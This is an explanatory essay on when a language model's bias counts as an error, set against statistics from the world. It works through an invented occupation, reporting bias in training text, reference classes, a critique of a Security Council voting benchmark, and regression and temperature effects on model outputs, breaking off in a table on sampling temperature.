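# When a Model's Bias Is an Error and When It Reflects the World It Was Trained On

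## What it means to call a model biased

Bias in artificial intelligence is a systematic departure of a model's estimates or outputs from some standard. A model here is a computer program that has learned patterns from data and uses them to predict, sort or write. Language models, which chatbots are built on, learn from very large collections of text. A statistician who calls a model biased may mean that its estimates tend to be too high or too low, a psychologist that its judgments contradict one another, and a lawyer that one group of people fares worse than another. The same output can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a claim of bias is hard to assess until the person making it names the standard.

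### An occupation with 20 women in every 100 workers

In beacon surveying, an invented occupation, 20 of every 100 workers are women. Someone asks three language models to describe a beacon surveyor, 100 separate times each, and counts the women in the answers. The first model describes 20 women, the second none, and the third 50.

With 20 women, the answers match the workforce and show readers the occupation as it stands. But suppose women are scarce in it because employers turned them away for decades. A critic could accept every figure and still object that the answers pass the result of that exclusion on to every reader, including girls who are choosing a career.

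If a model describes many surveyors and none are women, the overall picture is false, because a fifth of surveyors are women. This pattern is called modal output, which means giving the most common answer nearly every time instead of giving answers in their true proportions. It is also a form of exaggeration, because it makes a real difference between groups look larger than it is. Yet each answer, taken alone, is the best guess available. When guessing the sex of a random surveyor, a model that answers "woman" with probability *p* is right with probability 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero.

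With 50 women, the answers overstate women's share by 30 percentage points. They also represent men and women equally, which a teacher making a careers poster may want and some people consider the only fair portrayal.

| Women in 100 descriptions | Gap from the workforce | Expected correct guesses per 100 real surveyors | Equal showing of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 68 | no |
| 0 | 20 points too low | 80 | no |
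| 50 | 30 points too high | 50 | yes |

Each set of answers comes out best in one column and in no other.

### Bias as departure from a standard

The word "biased" has a neutral use as well as an accusing one. Antony (2022) gives the example of a biased coin, which tends to come up heads more often than tails, or the reverse, but has nothing wrong with it. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that debates about algorithms mix the two uses. They adopted the neutral one and defined bias as deviation from a standard, so there are as many kinds of bias as there are standards. An estimate that departs from the true population value shows statistical bias, a judgment that departs from a moral norm shows moral bias, and one that departs from the law shows legal bias.

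The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London's example is the share of women in two American professions, 7.8% in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases relative to it. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on the moral standard used and on how the gap arose, neither of which can be determined from the percentages alone. Danks and London think the engineering figure is more suspect because of the history of workplace discrimination against women, but they leave open the possibility that something wrongly keeps men out of speech pathology.

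Sometimes a developer can't meet one standard without violating another. A program that allocates health care will shape the future population, so its developers might train it on the distribution they want to see instead of the one that exists, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The law can force a similar choice when it forbids the use of a variable that carries real information, because a program that complies will predict less accurately.

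Waters and Honenberger (2025) argue in *AI biases as asymmetries* that this definition is too broad. Every crime departs from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails a tryout departs from the team's standard, but hardly anyone would call either a bias. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) offers a narrower, norm-theoretic account, in which an objectionable bias is a *systematic* departure from an objective norm or standard of correctness, so random error does not count. Kelly distinguishes this pejorative sense from the neutral sense, as in a biased coin.

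Even so, reviewers of Kelly's book have found systematic departures that do not look like biases. A basketball referee might misunderstand one rule and call the same foul wrongly every time, against both teams equally. The error is systematic and breaks the rules, but "incompetent" describes this referee better than "biased". Kelly answers such cases by saying that the account tidies up a messy concept for theoretical use and need not fit every ordinary use of the word. Kelly also notes that typical biases violate a symmetry standard, a requirement to treat like cases alike, which the referee meets. Waters and Honenberger define all bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context.

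The choice of definition probably matters little to someone assessing a model. In the broad, neutral sense, a bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, whether or not the departure is bad. A model that underestimates the size of every occupation by a tenth is biased in this sense, although no group comes off worse than another, and its users will want to know about the error. The broad sense lets an auditor measure a bias first and decide afterwards whether to condemn it.

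Not all philosophers accept that "bias" has a non-evaluative sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, recommends suspicion of the idea, and Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, sets out a functional account on which calling something a bias does not imply criticism. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, and on this account a bias is whatever assumption favors one of them. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above and uses that assumption to infer depth from shading, which usually works because the sun is overhead.

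Johnson's social example has the same structure. Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. A man who writes books about women's weakness in logic rejects her, a professed egalitarian rejects her because of a feeling that would not hold up under questioning, and an automated program trained on the records of past students also rejects her. The program compares Mary with past successful students, who were mostly men, without relying on any view about women. On the functional account, every learning system needs biases in this sense, because a system without any leaning would have no basis for preferring one prediction to another. The account does not distinguish good biases from bad ones, and Johnson accepts that this needs a further theory.

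### Accuracy, coherence and fairness

Waters and Honenberger argue that when a bias is unacceptable, it is almost always because it makes a system represent something less accurately, distribute resources or attention unfairly, or depart from a valid ideal of reasoning such as logic or probability theory. These three reasons rest on different standards, which call for different evidence.

The *accuracy standard* requires a model's estimates or outputs to match the facts about the world. To show that a model violates it, an auditor needs a real-world figure, outputs presented as describing the world, and a gap between the two that is too large to be chance. For example, if 20% of surveyors are women and a model described 100 surveyors drawn at random from that population, the number of women would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is 4. Fourteen women would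 not be unusual, but the chance of none is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about two in ten billion.

The *coherence standard* requires a model's judgments to fit one another, for example by obeying the probability rules. An auditor can check this without labour statistics. Suppose a model rates "this surveyor is a woman with a degree" as likelier than "this surveyor is a woman". These ratings are incoherent because every woman with a degree is a woman. Real proportions always obey the probability rules, so estimates that break them cannot all be accurate. Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong, as when a model puts women at 60% of surveyors and men at 40%.

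The *fairness standard* is a moral or legal demand about how people or groups are treated or portrayed. A numerical gap alone never shows a breach. To show one, the auditor has to state the demand, identify who is worse off and how, and demonstrate that the model does what the demand forbids. The harm may be in allocation, as when a screening program denies women interviews, or in portrayal, as when a chatbot's stories contain no women surveyors. Some fairness demands are stated as mathematical formulas, which can conflict with one another.

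Seppälä (2022) shows how a decision can be an error by one standard but not by another, using a dispute about human bias. Cesario, a critic of psychological experiments on bias, had argued that people who act on stereotypes in the laboratory may be making no error from a Bayesian perspective, that is, by the rules for combining evidence with prior information. Seppälä answers that psychologists may still have an ethical reason to call the decisions erroneous, because the decisions reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. They can both be right, because Cesario uses "error" to mean a failure of accuracy or coherence, while Seppälä uses it to mean a failure of fairness.

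A model can also breach more than one standard at once. Waters and Honenberger describe a model of consumer preferences whose training data are so unbalanced that it misrepresents how women behave. The model is inaccurate, and it is also unfair because it represents men better than women. Better data would correct both faults, but it would not satisfy the critic who objects to the figure of 20 women in 100, because that figure is already accurate.

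### Base rates, Bayes' rule and calibration

Tests of accuracy and coherence rely on a few ideas from probability. The *base rate* is how common a trait is in a group before anyone knows anything about the individual. Among beacon surveyors, the base rate of women is 20%. New information should move that figure, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Suppose half of the women joined the occupation in the last five years, against one in eight of the men. Out of 100 surveyors, 10 women and 10 men are then recent recruits, so the chance that a recent recruit is a woman is 10 in 20. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

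P(woman | recent) = P(recent | woman) × P(woman) ÷ P(recent) = (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8) = 0.5

The model that produced 50 women was wrong about surveyors in general but would have been exactly right about recent recruits. The difference is the *reference class*, the group whose statistics one applies to a particular case.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a model gives each of 1,000 surveyors a 20% chance of being a woman, and 200 of them are women, the model is well calibrated on that group. It may still be uninformative. A model that gives 50% for recent recruits and 12.5% for everyone else is equally well calibrated but more informative.

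### From the world to the output

Comparing a model's outputs directly with labour statistics skips several stages at which the figures can change. In the world, 20% of beacon surveyors are women. The share may be different in the training data. If novels and news stories mostly feature male surveyors, perhaps only 10% of the surveyors in the text are women. The *training world* is the world as the training data present it. The model then forms an internal estimate, the probabilities it computes before it produces a word, which may not match the training data exactly. The last stage is the output that a user reads.

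A language model's output can differ from its estimates. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule picks one. Suppose that after "The surveyor put down" the model gives "his" 80% and "her" 20%. If the rule draws words at random in those proportions, about 20 in 100 stories will have a female surveyor, but if it always picks the most likely word, none will. These probabilities are also estimates of how a text continues, not of how many women hold the job. A model whose stories contain only men may still give the correct figure when a user asks what share of beacon surveyors are women.

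*Post-training* can widen the gap. It follows a language model's first training on large text collections and shapes how the model answers. Developers supply examples of good answers, or pay people to choose between answers, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Post-training might raise the number of women in the stories from none to 50 without changing the answer to the statistical question.

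*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stack of layers: the world's texts, the collected corpus, later training, the instructions a company adds, and the conversation itself. Choices at one layer can have unintended effects. The filter for C4, a collection of web text for training models, was meant to remove harmful content, but in effect it stripped out African-American English and LGBTQ text. A model trained on C4 therefore has fewer examples of such text to learn from, however common it is elsewhere.

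The remedy for a bias depends on where the bias arises. Danks and London trace biases to the training data, the choice of information that a program uses, its processing, use outside the intended setting, and misreading of the results. A self-driving car that learned only in Pittsburgh may fit Pittsburgh's traffic perfectly and still be biased as a product for the whole United States. Processing biases are often deliberate. Statisticians, for example, accept a slightly biased estimator if its estimates vary less on small samples. Misreading occurs when someone takes a model's 100 stories about male surveyors as a sample of the workforce. The stories mainly mislead that reader and are less of a problem for one who wanted a single plausible character.

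### How researchers have used the word

Much research on model bias never states which standard it applies. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing and found that they used "racial bias" to mean quite different things. In one paper it meant that a program placed African-American names close to unpleasant words, and in others that a filter scored tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. About 16% of the papers gave only vague motives for studying bias or none, and 32% showed no apparent moral concern. Thirty papers named unfair allocation of resources or opportunities among their motives, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

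The vagueness has persisted. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, read 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues and found no working definition of bias in 155 of them (82%). Of those 155, 61 gave examples instead, and the rest relied on a mathematical measure. The ten years include some before the 2020 survey, so the 82% alone does not show that the survey failed. Stronger evidence is that Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly referred to the survey's advice when defining bias.

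Some areas of research do better. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reports that 75% of the papers in its narrower field give concrete definitions, though only 45% give clear normative reasoning. In a much larger study, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues used a program to group the abstracts of 6,520 articles by vocabulary. They found two broad conceptions of bias, one concerned with technical performance and the other with social consequences. Some researchers treated bias as just a parameter to tune. Abstracts can show how scattered a field's concerns are, but they are poor evidence of whether the full articles define their terms.

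A formal definition can also be unclear. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which presents a method for reducing bias in language models, defines bias as systematic deviation from a *reference distribution*, the proportions to which one compares a model's outputs. This distribution is to consist of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses", but those adjectives may imply different numbers of women among the beacon surveyors. A developer may intend 50, the labour statistics may justify 20, and people disagree about which of the two is fair.

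### Whether any standard is neutral

Poibeau (2024) argues in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models* that the norm "debiasing" needs does not exist. Nobody can turn opinions, tastes and preferences into objective facts. An association between gender and profession that one reader considers plain bias may look different in another country or from another political position, so removing it means adopting a point of view.

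Murray-Rust and colleagues make the more limited claim that, in general use of a language model, "biased" means biased relative to a standard that nobody has named. A system that makes decisions about people is judged against an outside standard, such as a law or a benchmark, but general use involves no decision to audit and nothing supplies a standard. They would rather ask what position a model's text comes from, who shaped that position, and who can challenge it.

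Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024) argue in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination* that calling a model "unbiased" rests on value judgments, whether the word means that the model matches reality or that it matches an ideal. Even someone who checks outputs against a country's labour statistics has assumed that reproducing the present state of affairs is desirable and has chosen whose statistics to trust. Yun and colleagues borrow a grid from Deery and Bailey in which "Dilemma Land" is accurate but falls short of the ideal, while "Fantasy Land" meets the ideal but misdescribes reality. For someone who believes in equal portrayal, the 20 women belong in Dilemma Land and the 50 in Fantasy Land.

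*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias presuppose an egalitarian view of justice. Because reasonable people dispute that view, the paper argues, a public accusation of bias can impose a contested morality on others.

These arguments show that choosing a standard involves values, but the result of applying one is still a matter of fact. Once someone has picked a country and a year, 20 women among 100 surveyors matches the workforce and zero does not, and even people who dislike the choice can check the count. Poibeau's case is also much stronger for some requests than for others. He cites a distinction between tasks that have a ground truth and tasks that don't, and puts bias in the second group. That seems right for a poem about a surveyor but wrong for the question of how many surveyors are women, because anyone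 who asks that is asking for an accurate figure.

The sceptics still leave room for judging models. Poibeau wants developers to disclose all their filtering and suit it to how the model is used, since an automatic content filter, a professional writing tool and a public chatbot need different treatment. Murray-Rust and colleagues want somebody to state positions, take responsibility for them and leave them open to challenge. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* develops a conception of bias meant to be justifiable to people who disagree about justice.

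*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) proposes a routine for this kind of openness in research on slanted news. Researchers should publish the exact text of their definitions, label the material under at least two conceptually different ones, and report how much the results vary. Someone auditing a model's descriptions of beacon surveyors could do the same, reporting that none of the 100 descriptions were of women, compared with 20 if they matched the workforce and 50 if they portrayed men and women equally. A reader could then reject either benchmark without doubting the count.

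## Choosing the real-world figures to compare a model with

The beacon surveyor example included the real-world figure, 20 women in every 100 surveyors. Someone auditing a real model has to find a figure, and the choice can determine whether the model looks accurate. The auditor can't rely on the model's training text for this figure, because text systematically misrepresents the world.

### Why text is a poor record of the world

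A language model's initial training scores it on how well it predicts text, usually by cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower is better. Suppose again that women are 20% of surveyors but only 10% of the surveyors in the training text. Where the text is about to reveal a surveyor's sex, a model that gives "woman" a 10% chance scores −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 on average, or about 0.325. A model that gives the true figure of 20% scores −0.1 ln 0.2 − 0.9 ln 0.8, or about 0.362, which is worse, so training rewards matching the text even where the text is wrong about the workforce.

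In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that harmful bias follows from the design of these models and that developers can't get rid of it while they keep that design. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and it is good to the extent that it approximates the texts people write. What people write depends on what is in their heads, which includes stereotypes as well as grammar and everyday physics, so a model that approximates their writing closely will pick up all of it.

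Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. A nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three are true in present-day America, but the first is part of the word's meaning, while the other two just happen to be true. Using blue work clothes to guess who is a nurse is harmless. Assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be offensive, even if the statistics support the guess. In the training text, all three are only patterns of words occurring together, so on Resnik's account the model has no basis for treating the third differently.

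Resnik explains well where a model's associations come from, but his argument that biased answers are inevitable is less convincing. He grants that a model can describe the difference between the three statements and that direct prompting can make its answers less biased. He replies that good answers to direct questions need not reflect the underlying associations, but an auditor can accept that and still check the answers users get. The dress example is also a complaint about fairness, because the statement about dresses is accurate, whereas text that gets the facts wrong causes a different problem.

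One reason text misrepresents how often things happen is *reporting bias*, the tendency of people to write about what is unusual or important and leave out what everybody takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, counted words in a Google data set drawn from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, so treating the counts as frequencies of events would imply that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. "Inhaled" outnumbered "exhaled" by nearly six to one, although people do both equally often. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

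Knext, a program that extracts general statements about the world from text, produced 31,168 statements that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time. It did somewhat better on murder and breathing, with 16,890 statements about murdering and 41,215 about breathing. Breathing is correctly the more frequent of the two, but the counts are still far too close.

Reporting bias can make a social group seem more or less common in text than it is in the world. Suppose 20 of every 100 beacon surveyors are women, and writers mention a surveyor's sex in 40% of cases when she is a woman, because they find it noteworthy, and in 5% of cases when he is a man. Readers would then learn the sex of 8 women and 4 men, so women would make up two thirds of the surveyors whose sex is mentioned. Novelists who rarely invent women surveyors would lower that share, and nobody can tell from the text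 alone which effect is larger.

But a modern model does more than count words, and it can learn from a biology textbook that everyone breathes. Recent evidence on how much reporting bias remains in trained models comes mainly from models trained on captioned images. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned images, while only about 0.2% of the data is relevant to reasoning about time. People captioning a photograph seldom add that it shows the moment before a game. The paper argues that concepts like "before" are hard to learn partly because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model can't apply what it learned from one to the other.

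The models do better on colour. Although writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, the models learn "yellow" and "banana" separately from many images and combine them. A text-only model has no images to correct it, but its training text may state that ripe bananas are yellow. So only some distortions in the training data reach the output, and an auditor has to compare the output with figures from outside the text to find out which.

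### Word associations and employment statistics

Researchers were comparing models with real-world figures before chatbots ran on large language models, using word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) describes how early studies scored a word's gender association. For "doctor", they measured its similarity to "man" and subtracted its similarity to "woman". A score above zero means the word is closer to "man".

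Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) scored 50 occupations in a similar way, using embeddings made from web text. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in American labour statistics. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with women's share of the people with each name was 0.84. In a passage that Resnik quotes, they called associations of this kind "simply veridical", in contrast to the problematic ones about race or gender.

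Garg and colleagues (2018) found a looser fit in embeddings made from news text. Women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its score, a correlation of about 0.7. They also made embeddings for each decade from older books and articles, and found that the associations changed along with women's share of occupations in the census over the twentieth century.

These correlations show that text carries real information about who does which job. They don't show that the associations are the right size, because a correlation stays the same when someone stretches, shrinks or shifts all the values on one side. Take four occupations and three models that estimate women's share of each:

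| Actual share of women | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 48% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 52% | 70% | 40% |
| 70% | 54% | 90% | 50% |

Each model's figures have a correlation of 1 with the real figures, even though model A shrinks every departure from an even split to a fifth of its size, model B doubles it, and model C puts every occupation 20 points too low. Embeddings are also harder to compare with real figures because their scores have no unit. If "surveyor" scores 0.08 towards "man", that score can't be compared directly with the 80% of surveyors who are men.

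A model can exaggerate an association relative to its training data or relative to real-world statistics, and the two are also easy to confuse. Cabello and colleagues illustrate association bias with a diagram in which a model links "man" to "soccer" more strongly than an empirical reference does, while an ideal world would have no link. Their reference can be either the underlying data or real-world statistics. The two give different results for the beacon surveyors. A model that describes 20 of every 100 surveyors as women doubles the share in its training text but matches the share in the workforce.

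### Country, year and breadth of the group

Even with official statistics, we have to choose which figures to compare a model with. Suppose a model describes 100 beacon surveyors and 35 are women. Northland, where the user lives, employs 10,000 surveyors, of whom 2,000 are women. Southland employs 5,000, of whom 3,250 are women. Northland also has 10,000 surveying assistants, half of whom are women. Some statistical tables list these assistants under the same heading as surveyors.

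| Reference class | Women | The model's 35% is |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyors in Northland, this year | 20% | 15 points too high |
| Surveyors in Northland, twenty years ago | 5% | 30 points too high |
| Surveyors and assistants in Northland | 35% | accurate |
| Surveyors in Southland | 65% | 30 points too low |
| Surveyors in both countries | 35% | accurate |

An auditor could reach almost any verdict by choosing which row to use. The combined figure for the two countries matches the model's output exactly but describes neither workforce. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A person or case belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone aren't enough to determine which group to use.

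In an audit, the user's request usually narrows the choice of figures. Someone who asks about surveyors in Northland today wants the first row, and the model's answer is wrong by 15 points. If the request is in a language spoken only in Southland, Southland is the natural comparison. When a user asks for "a surveyor" without any other clue, several rows are defensible, and an auditor who reports only one has assumed which one the user meant. Caliskan's and Garg's comparisons both used American figures, so their results concern American jobs. Anyone auditing the workers that chatbots invent also has to choose a country.

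The year of the figures matters because training text accumulates over decades, while labour statistics describe a particular date. If a model estimates that women make up 5% of the occupation in Northland, that figure might have been correct twenty years ago. Knowing this helps a developer find the cause of the error, but the answer is still wrong for a user who asked about the present.

A narrower group is more relevant to the request but usually provides less evidence. If a town has 25 surveyors and 5 are women, the town's share is exactly 20%. But as an estimate for similar towns, that figure has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 25), or 8 percentage points, so a model that answers 30% for such towns might well be right. With 2,500 surveyors and the same share, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and 30% would be clearly too high.

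### When the record measures something else

Even when statistics cover the right place, year and group, they may measure something other than what the model's output describes. Crime figures are the standard example. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents and 100 burglaries. Police patrol the first heavily and make an arrest for 40 of its burglaries, but for only 10 in the second. A model that estimates burglary arrests to be four times as common in the first district is accurate. If it gives the same ratio for burglaries, it is badly wrong, but an auditor who checks it against arrest records will pass it.

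The auditor's measure of the model can also be a poor stand-in for what the auditor cares about. Researchers often measure word associations because they care about fairness, but Cabello and colleagues use an invented example to show that removing a biased association can make a model less fair. A program sorts messages into positive, negative and neutral. People in the south use "northern" as a negative word, and people in the north don't use it. Removing the program's negative association with "northern" makes it worse at classifying southerners' messages and no better at classifying northerners'. In tests of widely used language models, Cabello and colleagues found no clear correlation between standard association scores and differences in performance between groups.

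### A benchmark built on Security Council votes

Countries are an unusually good test of this because some of what they do is on public record. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a draft resolution by voting against it. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) built five tests from 722 of the Council's records. They applied them to four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral-22B-Small and Qwen3-30B), all well behind the best models of late 2026.

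Choi and colleagues choose to define bias as distance from the real world rather than distance from an ideal world. They argue that equal treatment makes sense as an ideal for people, but that states behave differently from one another, so each country's baseline should come from its actual conduct. They took the same view in an earlier study, *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which called an identical baseline for all nations unrealistic.

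One test follows this definition closely. The model plays a country's representative and votes on 66 drafts that the Council did not adopt, and the researchers compare its votes with the country's real ones. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o-mini playing Russia voted against 63 of the drafts, while Russia had opposed 32. As China it voted against about 46, while China had opposed 12, and as the United Kingdom it voted against about 2, while the United Kingdom had opposed 16. These are plain errors of fact. *UNSC-Bench*, by Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, tested 26 models and found that without an assigned role they mostly voted yes and matched no permanent member's pattern. The role is essential to the comparison because votes cast without one aren't estimates of any country's conduct, so no country's record can show them to be wrong.

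In other tests, the models give opinions, such as which of two countries is more "uncooperative". Choi and colleagues had to construct a baseline for these. They gave a country half a point for each vote in favour, zero for an abstention and minus one for a vote against, then adjusted for how often it had proposed drafts of that kind. On the Council's function of maintaining peace, China ranks first and Russia last. Whether votes measure cooperation is open to dispute. Without the adjustment, France would score 5 over the 66 drafts and China 4.5, so the adjustment may decide which of them comes first. On six of the eight functions, all four models ranked China as less cooperative than the baseline did, but this is weaker evidence of error than the simulated votes.

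### What the veto record implies

The veto-attribution test does not follow the definition at all. Choi and colleagues show the model a resolution that the Council adopted, tell it to suppose that one permanent member had vetoed it, and ask which member most likely did so. Since no permanent member voted against any of these resolutions, they set every country's baseline at zero and count any blame placed on a country as bias against it.

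No model that answers the question can meet that baseline of zero, because every answer names a country. Even a model that spread its answers evenly would count as biased against all five countries. The reasoning behind the zero is also faulty, because it relies on the fact that nobody vetoed the resolution, which a model has to set aside to answer the question. The relevant figure is the conditional probability that a particular country cast the veto, given that one country did, and past vetoes are directly relevant to it.

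The official list of vetoes, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, has 38 blocked drafts from 2013 to 2024, the years the 2025 study covered. Russia vetoed 30 of them, 19 alone and 11 with China. The United States vetoed 8, always alone, and France and the United Kingdom vetoed none. The question involves a single veto, so the closest match is the 27 drafts that one country blocked alone. Over a longer period, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 42 Russian, 27 American and 19 Chinese vetoes since 1990. The table shows both sets of figures beside each model's answers, as rounded percentages.

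| Country | Lone vetoes, 2013–2024 | All vetoes since 1990 | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 70 | 48 | 89 | 68 | 54 | 37 |
| United States | 30 | 31 | 3 | 11 | 32 | 60 |
| China | 0 | 22 | 5 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On either record, the five countries' shares are unequal, so a model that blamed them all equally would be far off. The zero baseline makes GPT-4o-mini look biased against both Russia and the United States. Compared with actual vetoes, it names the United States about twice as often as it should but Russia too rarely, which reverses the benchmark's finding on Russia.

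The comparison may wrongly make Mistral's 89% for Russia look excessive, because the question asks for the most likely country each time. The best answer is the country that most often vetoes similar drafts, even if others sometimes veto them. Under the agenda item that includes the Palestinian question, the United States blocked six of the eight vetoed drafts from 2013 to 2024, and Russia and China together blocked the other two. On all other subjects, Russia took part in 28 of 30 vetoes. A well-informed guesser would name the United States for resolutions about the Palestinians and Russia for nearly everything else, which could easily add up to 89% for Russia. The same reasoning makes GPT-4o-mini's answers harder to defend, since most of the Council's resolutions concern subjects other than the Palestinians.

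The suspicion behind the zero baseline has some merit. The Council adopted these resolutions, so they may differ from the drafts that countries veto, and a model that names Russia for a resolution Russia proposed is probably relying on reputation. But this calls for a better baseline than zero. The benchmark's data include each country's vote on every resolution, so the researchers could check whether a model tends to name countries that abstained, and whether its answer changes with the text.

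The choice of period matters here as it did for the surveyors. Since 1946 the Soviet Union and Russia have cast 156 of 320 vetoes, or 49%, but 51 of those blocked applications for UN membership. Without membership votes their share falls to 40%, against 33% for the United States. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on the Council's procedure, objects to a newspaper comparison of the two countries, arguing that raw totals need adjusting before they show how often a member has blocked action on peace and security. Recent vetoes add to both countries' totals. The United States vetoed two drafts on the Middle East in 2025. In September 2026, Russia and China blocked a resolution on monitoring sanctions against Iran, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026).

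Vetoes also undercount opposition, much as arrests undercount offences, because a draft that gets fewer than nine votes in favour fails without a veto. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, and the Council then defeated a Russian one by three votes to one with eleven abstentions. Lederer (2026) points out in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the United States did not need its veto. The 2025 study's figures suggest that the United States often opposes drafts that fail without its veto. It voted against 27 of the 66 failed drafts, but the official list has only 8 American vetoes for the same years. Russia voted against 32 and cast 30 vetoes. A model should therefore put the two countries much closer together when asked which country opposes the most drafts than when asked which casts the most vetoes.

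A baseline of zero causes similar trouble in the benchmark's headline test. Choi and colleagues give the model a failed draft with its voting record, ask for neutral headlines, and measure whether these resemble headlines that show a country supporting the draft or opposing it. They count the model as unbiased if its headlines resemble both kinds equally. Headlines about Russia leaned slightly towards opposition in all four models, and headlines about France towards support. France had voted for 40 of the 66 drafts and against 15, while Russia had voted for 32 and against 32, so accurate headlines would make France look more supportive than Russia. China's result is more suspicious, because headlines about it leaned towards opposition in three of the four models even though it had voted for 33 drafts and against only 12.

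## Measuring whether outputs match, shift or exaggerate the facts

Once an auditor has chosen the official figures, they can find the gap for one occupation by subtraction. Suppose a model describes 6 women among 100 beacon surveyors when the true number is 20. The model may describe too few women in every occupation, or it may exaggerate the majority in each occupation, whichever sex that is. The auditor needs the model's figures for many occupations to tell which.

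### Fitting a line through many occupations

The usual method is regression, which fits a line or curve to a set of points. Each occupation is a point, with the official share of women on the horizontal axis and the share in the model's outputs on the vertical. If the model matches the facts, the points lie along the diagonal. A line steeper than the diagonal indicates exaggeration, and a shallower one indicates dampening. A line parallel to the diagonal but above or below it indicates a uniform shift. Kay, Matuszek and Munson used this approach in 2015 to audit the pictures of workers in Google Image Search.

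The three models in the earlier table of four occupations all had a perfect correlation with the official figures, but regression can distinguish them. Model A has a slope of 0.2 and model B a slope of 2. Model C has a slope of 1, but its line lies 20 points too low.

The shift is how far the line is above or below the diagonal. Unless the slope is exactly 1, the shift depends on where the auditor measures it. Model B's line meets the diagonal at 50%, so the shift there is zero. For an occupation with 36% women, the line gives 22%, a shift of minus 14 points.

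Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, fit a curve instead of a straight line, because shares can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α + β(*x* − *m*)

Here *p* is the model's share of women in an occupation, *x* is the official share, and *m* is the median official share across the occupations, about 36%. The intercept α gives the model's share at the median occupation, which is then converted into percentage points above or below *m*. The slope β shows how fast the model's share rises with the official one, and a larger β makes the S-shaped curve steeper. An accurate model would have an α of ln(0.36 ÷ 0.64), or about −0.58, and a β of about 4.3 near the median.

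Entropy measures how varied a model's answers are within one occupation. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. With two sexes, it is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for 80/20, and zero when every answer is the same, so an entropy far below that of the real workforce suggests modal output. Entropy doesn't show which group is in the majority, so a model that described 80 women and 20 men would get the same 0.72 as one that described 20 women and 80 men.

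### How sampling settings exaggerate an accurate estimate

The rule that picks a model's words usually has a setting called temperature, *T*. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model correctly estimates the surveyors' 80/20 split, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, giving 0.64 and 0.04. After rescaling, the 80% share becomes 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94%.

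| Sampling rule | Men / women in the output | Correct guesses per 100 surveyors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 67 / 33 | 60 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1 | 80 / 20 | 68 | 0.72 |
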